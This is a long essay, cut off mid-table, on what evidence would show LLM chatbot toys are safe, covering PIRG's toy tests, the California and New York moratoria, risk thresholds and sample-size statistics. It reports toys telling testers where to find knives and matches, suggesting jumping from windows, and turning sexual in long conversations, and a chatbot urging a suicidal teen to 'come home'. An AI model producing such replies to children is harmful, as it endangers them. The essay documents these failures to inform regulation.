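# What it would take to show that an open-ended conversational product is safe enough to sell

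## Talking toys, the laws that stopped their sale, and the missing exit criterion

A chatbot toy is a stuffed animal, doll or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection that lets a child talk with a large language model (LLM). An LLM, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to compose a new reply to whatever a user says. In the autumn of 2026, California and New York enacted laws against making or selling these toys, for about four years in California and five in New York. The sponsors of both laws called them pauses to give lawmakers and experts time to make the toys safe. Neither law specifies what evidence would show that a toy is safe.

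The same difficulty arises with any *open-ended conversational product*, meaning one that accepts any natural-language input and composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Nobody can list what people will say to a chatbot, so a manufacturer can't test one the way it can test a car seat, against a list of crashes.

### Scripts and language models

Conversational toys are older than LLMs. In 2015 Mattel released Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded a child's voice while the child held down her belt buckle. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software chose the best-fitting reply from thousands of lines scripted by writers, and the doll spoke it. She could also bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, an annual toy survey by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a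 consumer advocacy group. They report that Mattel withdrew the doll after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

Children could say anything to Hello Barbie, but the doll had a finite set of replies, so a reviewer could read them all. At a minute a line, five thousand lines would take about two working weeks. Reading them would not have settled every question, because a reply that something sounds fun is harmless after one remark and dangerous after another. But a careful reviewer could have removed in advance any line that might cause harm in the wrong context.

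An LLM toy has no such list. The set of everything users could say to a product is its *input space*, which includes whole conversations as well as single messages because each of the model's replies depends on what came before. *Guardrails* are any measures makers use to try to prevent harmful replies, such as further training of the model, standing instructions to it, or a filter that checks the text before the toy speaks it.

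A talking toy can give dangerous advice without using any word that a filter for sex, drugs and weapons would catch. In the New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored New York's law, published one tester's exchange with Miko, a robot for children. The tester said they loved jumping, then that they loved jumping from high things, and finally asked where else they could jump from besides a bunk bed. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and reminded the tester to be safe.

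### What the testers found

For the 2025 survey, PIRG's researchers bought four toys. One, a plastic robot called Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The others were Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12 (unrelated to the AI model of that name); Miko 3, a $199 wheeled robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, which gave no age range. Murray and colleagues asked the toys about finding and using guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and asked in various ways about sex, illegal drugs and violence. They also looked at privacy, parental controls, and what each toy did when a user wanted to stop playing.

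The toys mostly avoided the mature topics in short exchanges. They differed more on dangerous objects. Grok usually said it did not know where to find them, though it did name a kitchen drawer as the place for plastic bags. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, gave likely places for plastic bags and matches. Kumma was the least restrictive of the three, giving locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes in the same reply as advice to ask an adult.

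Kumma did worse in longer conversations. In sessions of ten minutes to an hour, the bear discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced some that the researcher had not mentioned. It ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. Grok stayed within its limits in both short and long sessions. Miko 3 avoided the problem because, in its ordinary mode, it appeared to keep nothing from one question to the next, so no long conversation could build up. This makes the toy a duller companion, but it also reduces the range of possible inputs to something close to single messages.

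Some smaller findings affect what a proof of safety would have to cover. Kumma's owner could switch the bear to other models through a web page. The bear gave its most detailed answer about matches, a four-step lesson in lighting one with warnings before and after, while running Mistral Large, another company's model. Evidence about the bear as FoloToy shipped it would not have covered that answer. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and began to talk about the game. The possible inputs to a voice-operated toy therefore include words it mishears.

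These tests show that the toys could give such answers, but not how often they would. The researchers were adults, at times persistent ones, and they conceded that a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the way they had. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions, which is why Murray and colleagues described their transcripts as a sample. Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a toy telling a child how to light a match. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and estimating it requires the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use. PIRG found hazards, but estimating their risks would require knowing, for example, how often five-year-olds ask about matches and what they do after the toy answers.

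The day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies and FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, according to a December 2025 news article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. By December Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG's testers could no longer get it to give the lesson on matches or talk about kinks.

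A year later PIRG tested seven toys. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo, which markets its Smart AI Bunny for children as young as three, had announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests. In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it also told testers where to find bleach, batteries and knives. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters grew less reliable as conversations went on.

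FoloToy's repair held up under retesting and Alilo's did not. Both companies had mentioned a review, and before the retest parents had no good way to tell which repair would hold up. Kumma's clean result applies only to the version of the bear that was tested. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports PIRG's complaint that it has become less clear which model now runs the bear's conversations. If FoloToy changes the model, transcripts from earlier tests will no longer describe the product on sale.

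### Two laws that end by date

The 2025 findings directly informed the debate in California. For a hearing in June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis, *SB 867* (2026), that contrasted Hello Barbie's script with toys that can respond to any question and quoted Kumma's replies at length. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar bill on November 24, too late to affect that year's holiday shopping.

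| | California, SB 867 | New York, S.9408A |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 10, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | Ninetieth day after signing (February 22, 2027) |
| Lapses | January 1, 2031 | Five years after taking effect (February 2032) |
| Toys covered | Physical products for play by children under 16 | Toys for children of 12 and under |
| Who enforces it | Anyone who suffers injury from a violation, by lawsuit; at least $1,000 in damages per violation | The attorney general; up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
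| Study, safety standard or exemption on evidence | None | None |

The California and New York laws are both *moratoria*, bans on selling a category of product that legislators intend to be temporary. Each law has a *sunset date*, when it lapses unless legislators renew it, but no *exit criterion*, a stated condition that would end the moratorium, or exempt a product from it, as soon as someone met it.

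The bans in SB 867 and New York's act would end on their scheduled dates, no earlier if someone built a faultless toy next spring and no later if the toys grew steadily worse. In the version that GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces from the official record, SB 867's ban consists of two sentences. The first forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, and the second repeals the first on January 1, 2031. No agency has the task of writing a standard in the meantime. New York's act also provides that once a court is satisfied that a defendant has broken the ban, the attorney general need not prove that the toy injured anyone. A clean safety record would therefore not help a maker, who would be in the same position as FoloToy in November 2025.

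New York's legislators came closer to asking for evidence in their first draft. The original print of March 10, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would have required four senior officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, to report within four years on the risks and benefits of chatbot toys. The report's fifteen topics included educational value, emotional dependency, the replacement of human company, effects at different stages of development, how a toy responds to signs that a child is in danger, and whether parents use the parental controls that makers offer. Hochul signed the amended A print, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which does not require a study.

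When the Senate passed S.9408A in June, Gounardes's press release still described the study, in which a task force would examine the toys' risks during the five years. *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, from the legislative tracker MultiState, reported the same. New York often amends a new law in the session after the governor signs it, so the study may still be restored, but no amendment had done so by early December 2026.

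Even the deleted study would not have provided an exit criterion. Officials would have had to describe risks and benefits without an acceptable level of risk being set, and the ban would have expired at least a year after the report's deadline, whatever they concluded. Legislators could have used the report to decide what to do next. Gounardes's office said in the release that after five years lawmakers can extend the ban or permit the toys, perhaps with regulation.

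Supporters of the moratorium may not agree on what they are waiting for. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, told the Assembly committee that the moratorium gives policymakers and experts time to develop safety standards, which implies that a good enough toy could exist. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California objected to products that simulate companionship with children, and a filter on bad words would not resolve that objection. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on the toys, told Giella that the pause would let companies and regulators work out what role AI should play in children's lives, "if any". People with all of these views can vote for the same bill because the moratorium ends on a set date, whereas they would have had to settle their differences before agreeing on an exit criterion.

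The Civil Justice Association of California, an opponent, complained that the bill restricted an emerging technology "without clear, objective standards", meaning that companies could not tell whether the ban covered their products. The complaint applies at least as well to how a product could be released from the ban.

The same two states did set conditions for chatbots on phones and computers. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a California law of September 2026 that requires developers to identify the dangers a model poses to children, document their efforts to remove them, and let an independent auditor check their compliance. (Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, AB 1064, in 2025.) New York's October law forbids a dozen listed features when a companion chatbot talks with anyone under 18. Toy makers in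 these states have no such conditions to meet, so they can only wait or remove the chatbot.

### Where the statutes draw the line

To write a law against talking toys, drafters had to define which kind of conversation it would cover. SB 867 applies to a "companion chatbot", which it defines as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. New York took its term, "AI companion", from its 2025 chatbot law, which WSHU (2025), a public radio station, summarized as covering systems that simulate human relationships.

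Both definitions depend more on whether a toy sustains a relationship than on how it produces its words, which gives odd results in borderline cases. Hello Barbie could recall a child's news for weeks, so a lawyer could argue that even a scripted doll like this sustains a relationship. The makers of Miko 3, which runs on an LLM, might argue that the robot doesn't sustain one because it forgets each question after answering it.

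A federal proposal instead draws the line at open-ended conversation. S. 5171, a US Senate bill, would commission a study but would not stop any sales. Its substitute text by Senator Tammy Duckworth, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), defines a chatbot as AI that accepts input and converses "in an open-ended natural-language or multimodal manner", where "multimodal" covers images and sound as well as words. The definition excludes systems with scripted outputs, such as Hello Barbie, and systems with a narrow purpose, such as customer service or help with shopping. It also excludes teaching products that work within a closed curriculum and clinical products that work within a closed medical domain, provided that neither can hold open-ended conversations beyond it.

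SB 867 excludes customer-service bots and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. It also excludes video game characters whose replies are limited to the game, provided they "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or carry on a dialogue about other topics unrelated to the game.

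How hard it is to show that a game character "cannot" leave the subject of the game depends on how the character is built. If it chooses its lines from a script, the studio can simply produce the script. If it runs on an LLM with instructions to stick to the game, the studio has to show that no possible series of remarks from any player would make it leave the subject. Having guardrails does not prove this, since Kumma had them too. The same difficulty applies to the tutor under S. 5171, which must not be "capable" of leaving its curriculum. SB 867 therefore comes close to requiring proof of safety for products to stay outside the ban, although it requires none for the toys it bans.

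### Unlimited inputs, a short list of harms

A child can say an unlimited number of things to a talking stuffed animal, but the toy can harm the child in only a limited number of ways. Without hands or wheels, it can do little more than speak, record, and win the child's affection. PIRG's researchers and the legislators kept naming the same six harms: directions to dangerous objects, encouragement of dangerous acts, sexual talk, emotional dependence, less time with other people, and misuse of recordings. New York's abandoned study used fourteen headings for harms, plus a catch-all.

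This makes the problem easier to solve than the number of possible inputs suggests. Ten thousand ways of asking about matches all lead to one hazard, and a parent who keeps the matches on a high shelf lowers the risk from all of them. The page may be missing an entry, however, which is why the catch-all was there. Cross told Daily Voice that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first generation raised with AI companions has grown up. Such a harm might come from years of pleasant conversation with no single bad reply, so a tester who reads transcripts for bad replies would miss it.

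Suppose a company has sold one million talking plush bears for children aged 5 to 8. The bear runs on an LLM and remembers what its owner tells it, so both state laws cover it. If each bear holds three conversations a day, and one conversation in a million includes usable instructions for lighting a match, about three children will hear such instructions every day, or roughly 1,100 a year. Most of them will have no matches within reach or will lose interest, but some may try to light one. A tester who held a thousand conversations with the bear would very probably never encounter the fault.

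The call for proof has spread from legislatures to retailers. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent testing shows that they are safe, the children's advocacy group Fairplay announced (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*). By December 3, Amazon had removed a number of the toys and said that brands must get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay's Rachel Franz objected that it was unclear how the approval would work (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). A day later, Fairplay announced that eBay was removing the toys too (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). In Britain, 52 members of Parliament's two houses want the toys off the shelves until someone has proved them safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government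 Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*).

Independent testing is the most concrete of these demands, and Kumma has already had some. PIRG tested the bear in 2026, and it cut off the conversations it should have cut off. Few of the campaigners would accept that as proof of safety, and they would be right not to, because a small team of adults tried a sample of questions on one version of one toy. But if that is too little, somebody has to say how much would be enough. California's ban lapses at the end of 2030 unless legislators renew it, and the question is what evidence Kumma's maker could give them by then that should change a careful legislator's vote.

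## What "safe enough" can mean

How much evidence a toy maker must produce depends on what the evidence must show. "The bear never explains how to light a match", "the bear hardly ever does" and "the company did what it reasonably could to prevent it" are separate claims, and a legislator who asks for a safe toy could mean any of them. In safety engineering, a *risk threshold* is the highest level of risk at which a product still counts as safe enough. Some standards set such a threshold, while others look at costs, benefits or the maker's conduct. The table applies six standards to the imaginary plush bear.

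| Standard | The bear passes if | Evidence needed | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | It is incapable of a listed harm | Proof that no conversation leads to the harm | The maker, though anyone could refute it with one transcript |
| Absolute threshold | The harm occurs no more often than a fixed rate | An estimate of the rate, from tests and real use | The maker, with independent testers checking |
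| Comparative threshold | It is no worse than what the child would otherwise use | A comparison of children with and without the bear | Independent researchers |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The risk is below an upper limit, and reducing it further would take grossly disproportionate effort | A risk estimate and a costed list of further guardrails | The maker, to a regulator's satisfaction |
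| Benefit against risk | Its benefits outweigh its remaining risks | Trials that measure both | The maker, or researchers it pays |
| Process standard | The maker has taken reasonable steps | Records of tests, design decisions and repairs | The maker, with an auditor checking |

### Zero tolerance and the Delaney clause

The classic zero-tolerance law in the United States is about food. *FDA bans red dye No. 3* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) recounts how Congressman James Delaney made sure that a 1958 law on food additives ruled out any additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congress extended the rule to dyes in 1960. The rule sets no acceptable dose or cancer rate, so an additive is unsafe by law once an appropriate test finds that it causes cancer in rats.

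In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put a user's lifetime risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the exception in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges accepted that the risks were trivial, but concluded "with some reluctance" that Congress had left the agency no room to ignore them. They also saw that the rule could make people less safe, because a company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning.

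Another appeals court rejected a similar exception for four pesticides, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Les v. Reilly* (1992). In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues in food to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" but left other additives under the Delaney clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its authorization of Red No. 3, a dye in candy and frosting, "as a matter of law" because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, through a mechanism that humans do not have. The agency said in the same announcement that the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people.

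A zero-risk rule for toys, like the Delaney clause for food additives, would ban a talking bear over a single transcript of it explaining how to light a match, whether this happened once in ten conversations or once in a billion. California's vetoed AB 1064 came close to such a rule by requiring that a children's chatbot be "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms. To satisfy a zero-risk rule, the maker would have to show that no harmful conversation is possible, which no number of clean test conversations can prove.

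The food laws contain a milder version of the zero-risk rule. Regulators could allow a cancer-causing drug for livestock if approved methods of examination would find no residue of it in the food, according to Regulation magazine's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985). A toy law could copy this by prescribing a set of test conversations and banning any toy that failed one. "Zero" would then mean "too rare for the test to find", and a more sensitive test could make a toy illegal even though the toy had not changed.

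Zero tolerance also gives a maker good reason to block the whole subject of fire, because a single bad transcript would count as a failure. If a child had already lit a match and asked the bear what to do, the bear could not tell the child to put it out and fetch an adult.

### A fixed rate, or a comparison

Other industries accept that some harm will happen and limit how often, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

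These limits apply to accidents and deaths, whereas testers of a talking bear count bad replies. To convert bad replies into accidents or deaths, someone has to estimate every step in between. For example, with the previous section's one-in-a-million fault, about 1,100 children a year hear how to light a match. If one in a hundred of them tried it, and one in ten attempts seriously injured someone, there would be about one serious injury a year among a million children. The risk of death would be lower still, so the bear would be broadly acceptable by the nuclear regulators' figures, even though it tells three children a day how to light a match. But nobody has measured what fraction of children would try it, and if it were one in ten instead of one in a hundred, there would be about eleven serious injuries a year.

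The unit used for the limit also matters. Suppose the maker updates the bear so that it starts three more conversations a day, all of them about dinosaurs. The same 1,100 children hear about matches, but the rate per conversation halves, so a bear that had failed a per-conversation limit might now pass. A limit per child per year would avoid this. Regulators also have to decide whether to limit each harm separately or all of them together. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The list for toys has six harms, so separate limits of one in a million would allow a total risk of six in a million.

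A comparative threshold doesn't require a number, but someone has to choose what to compare the product with. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) points out that a child who can't have an AI teddy bear may still have a tablet or phone with chatbots on it, with fewer safeguards and no transcript for a parent to read. Hinduja and a colleague surveyed US teenagers and found that three in five had used a conversational chatbot, and that nearly half of those had had at least one harmful experience. If five-year-olds would otherwise use the same apps, a mediocre AI bear might be an improvement. But the survey covered teenagers, and a five-year-old's alternative may well be an ordinary teddy bear, which can't tell a child where to find knives.

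Research on loneliness shows how much the answer can depend on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as a human stranger did. In another, texting daily with a chatbot relieved it less than texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer. By the same logic, the bear could be safe enough for a child who would otherwise spend the afternoon alone with a screen but not for one who has two sisters to play with. By this standard, the bear would also count as safer if phone chatbots got worse, even if the bear itself stayed the same.

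### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law is built on a standard that requires employers to weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it. Under a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an employer could leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

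In practice the test applies to a middle band of risks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. The upper limit is important for a new product because, if nobody has yet invented a good guardrail for long conversations, the lowest practicable risk could still be unacceptably high.

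Suppose a second model could check every reply before the bear speaks it, for $2 per bear per year, and would catch nine in ten of the match lessons. The maker would pay $2 million a year to prevent about one serious injury. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the filter only if preventing the injury were worth more than $2 million. Under ALARP the maker might have to install it even if the injury were valued at less, because it could refuse only if the cost were grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE gives no fixed ratio, only the principle that the larger the initial risk, the larger the disproportion must be before the maker can refuse.

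Inspectors usually avoid such sums by asking whether a company follows recognized good practice. A company that does something else has to show that its measures work at least as well. Toy regulators could apply this test now. Kumma's repair suggests that a toy can cut off inappropriate conversations even when they are long, so a regulator that recognized this as good practice could require Alilo to do the same or something equally effective. HSE cautions, though, that one company's high standard doesn't become the legal minimum just because that company adopted it.

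HSE accepts that upgrading older plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. If a guardrail needs a better chip, new toy bears may have to include it while the million already sold stay as they are. A child with an old bear would then face a different risk from a child with a new one, yet both risks would officially be as low as reasonably practicable.

ALARP also assumes that the activity will continue. Makers can use it to show that they have done enough to reduce the risk of a talking bear, but not to answer parents who see no need for one and have asked whether it should exist at all.

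### Benefits and reasonable steps

Answering that question requires evidence of the toy's benefits. US law requires weighing benefits against risks for medical devices, which need a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The most plausible benefit of talking toys is better language skills. In one trial covered by the review *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, kindergartners with ADHD gained more expressive vocabulary from reading with a chatbot than from reading with a parent. A smaller pilot, *Implementation of a Generative AI-Powered Digital Interactive Platform for Clinical Language Therapy*, recruited 22 children aged 2 to 12 with language delays, of whom 19 finished. It had no control group, and only the five children who practiced for more than 15 hours over six weeks improved significantly.

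Neither study tested a plush companion, so the bear's maker would have to run its own trial. It could not rely on customer satisfaction as evidence of safety. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful (AJMC 2026), perhaps because chatbots tend to agree with people. The pilot suggests a harder problem, because if only heavy use improves a child's language, a psychologist worried about dependence would see a warning in the same hours of use that produce the benefit.

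A process standard judges what the maker did, so it does not require this measurement. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, includes such a standard. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an operator that knows a user is a minor must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Kumma bear has no screen, but in PIRG's transcripts it described kinks and asked which would be the most fun to explore. A lawyer could argue that this was neither an image nor a direct statement, so the law did not require measures to prevent it.

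A dangerous toy can meet even a well-drafted process standard. After Alilo announced a rigorous review, its bunny failed again. A regulator could require the review to include a retest, but the retest would need a pass mark, and setting one means choosing an acceptable failure rate. Process standards work better as a supplement to a limit on that rate, because an auditor can check compliance before anyone knows how often the toy fails.

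### Harms that no single transcript shows

A reader can usually recognize an acute harm, such as dangerous instructions, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, in one transcript. Slow harms, such as dependence, displaced human contact and effects on development, become visible only over months. A bear that holds three ten-minute conversations a day takes up about 180 hours a year. It could meet the strictest limit on bad outputs and still do harm if those hours would otherwise have gone to friends. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint in *JAMA Pediatrics*, notes that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice, which a child has to practice.

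The two kinds of harm can occur in one conversation. The committee's analysis recounts a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown isolated during months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. He had told it that he thought about killing himself. On his last night he said he could come home to it and the chatbot urged him to, an exchange that would seem affectionate to someone who read nothing else.

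Research on young children with AI toys has barely begun. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, and interviewed each child and a parent. The children hugged the toy and told it they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, called itself a happy little bot and changed the subject. One such reply does little damage, but the researchers worry that a child may take feelings to the toy instead of to an adult and get no comfort from either. They kept the study small to observe the children closely, so it can't show how common any of this is.

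Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions. When the toys broke down or behaved unexpectedly, the children tested and provoked them, and their play grew more adversarial. This weakens the defense that only adult testers try to make a toy misbehave. In the largest of these studies, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, had 76 children aged 7 to 9 design chatbot versions of their own toys in a two-week school workshop. The children mostly asked the chatbots who they were and what they knew. This helps estimate what children will say to a bear, but they may ask different things in bed than in a classroom. None of the three studies observed children at home over several months.

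The longer studies are about older people:

- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and then, about a year later, the 439 who came back. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. The analysis included a statistical correction for dropouts, but 63% of the sample had gone.
- *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. A broader measure pointed the other way, with people who felt less connected turning to chatbots more. The participants' average age was 40, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

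Both studies are consistent with chatbots causing some harm, but neither assigned people to use a chatbot, so lonely people's preference for chatbots could explain much of the pattern. A five-year-old who is still learning what friendship is may react more strongly than a 40-year-old, or may lose interest in the bear after two weeks, as children often do with toys. Better measures would also help, since *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that some questionnaires on AI dependence may not distinguish emotional reliance from ordinary reliance on a useful tool.

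For slow harms, the comparative standard is the most informative, despite its trouble with alternatives. Researchers could randomly give some families the talking bear and others an identical silent one, then measure the children's language, friendships and time with other people a year later. ALARP is useful before such results exist, because a regulator can require cheap precautions without knowing exactly how large the harm is. For example, the Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. Zero tolerance is of little use here because no single reply constitutes dependence.

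### Who should set the number

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behavior. He compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as flying and hunting, and estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they found acceptable, and many thought the existing risks of familiar technologies were too high. Strong sales of AI toys would therefore be poor evidence that the public finds their risks acceptable. Starr's distinction is also hard to apply to the bear, because the parent chooses the risk but the child is exposed to it.

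The case for experts is that they can estimate the risk of a one-in-a-million fault, which neither a parent nor a legislator can observe. But their estimates rest on assumptions, and the judges in *Public Citizen* noted that choosing among these is always partly a matter of policy. The guess about how many children try a match is one such assumption. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set thresholds for advanced AI, because companies have an incentive to decide after the fact that whatever risk they found is acceptable. For now, they recommend using thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable.

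Arthur Flemming, the health secretary whose testimony shaped the 1960 dye law, wanted scientists to decide whether a substance caused cancer and elected representatives to decide whether any amount of it was tolerable. If scientists ever found a safe dose, he said, the government would ask Congress for authority to allow it. This approach is democratic but slow. Congress relaxed the rule for pesticides after 38 years and has not relaxed it for dyes, so the FDA had to ban Red No. 3 even though it did not believe the risk was real.

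Parents know their own child, and families disagree reasonably about how much company a toy should provide. An app that shows transcripts, as Hinduja suggests, would help parents. But reading three ten-minute conversations a day would take three and a half hours a week, and *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that parents and teenagers describe teenagers' use of AI companions differently. A parent also cannot consent on behalf of neighbors, who could be harmed if a child starts a fire in an apartment building.

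These arguments favor a different decision-maker for each kind of harm. Legislators should set the limit for acute harms, or name an agency that can set and revise it, because these harms are too rare for parents to see and can affect people who never bought the toy. Parents can reasonably decide more about slow harms, since they are the ones who notice when a child stops asking to have friends over. But they would still need the results of a year-long trial to know what to look for, and a maker has little reason to pay for one unless the law requires it.

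## What testing can show when the inputs cannot be listed

A limit on acute harms is useful only if someone can check whether a toy meets it. Testers can look for these harms by talking to the toy and reading its replies. Ideally they would test every conversation a child could have with it.

### Why nobody can test every conversation

Suppose a child with a 5,000-word vocabulary says ten words to the plush bear. Each word could be any of the 5,000, which gives 5,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, possible utterances. Five such utterances in a row give about 10¹⁸⁵ possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion utterances a second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to try every ten-word utterance once, which is more than 20 billion times the age of the universe.

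Most of these utterances are nonsense, but excluding the nonsense would still leave too many to test. If only one in a trillion trillion made sense, ten trillion would remain, and they could form 10⁶⁵ sequences of five. Nonsense also needs testing, because young children talk nonsense to their toys and a toy can mishear sense as nonsense. An LLM also usually picks its words partly at random, so one harmless reply does not guarantee that the next reply to the same input will be harmless.

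If a bridge holds a ten-ton truck, engineers can infer that it will hold a nine-ton one, so they don't have to test it with every possible truck. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software doesn't allow this kind of inference, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A talking toy bear that responds well to "Where are the matches?" might still give a bad answer to "How do birthday candles get their fire?"

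### What a clean sample shows

Testers can instead hold a random sample of conversations that matches the operational profile, so that each kind of conversation turns up as often as it does in real use. Let *p* be the share of all such conversations that end in a severe failure. One random conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a bear with a failure rate of *p* would get through by luck only 5% of the time:

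(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, for example, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

People usually call such a result "95% confidence", which means that a bear this bad or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a bear that has passed is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how good the bear was likely to be before the test.

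The test can also allow one failure. The probability of seeing no more than one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 4.7/*p*. But the tester has to choose the rule in advance. If a maker plans for 3/*p* conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.7/*p*, a bear exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and will pass 7.6% of the time.

If a million plush bears each have three conversations a day, they have about 1.1 billion a year. Suppose legislators will tolerate an average of at most ten severe failures a year, such as the bear urging a child to climb out of a window. The limit is about nine failures per billion conversations, and the maker needs about 330 million test conversations without a severe failure to show that the bear meets it.

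| Severe failures tolerated per year | Highest acceptable rate per conversation | Test conversations, no failures | Test conversations, one failure allowed |
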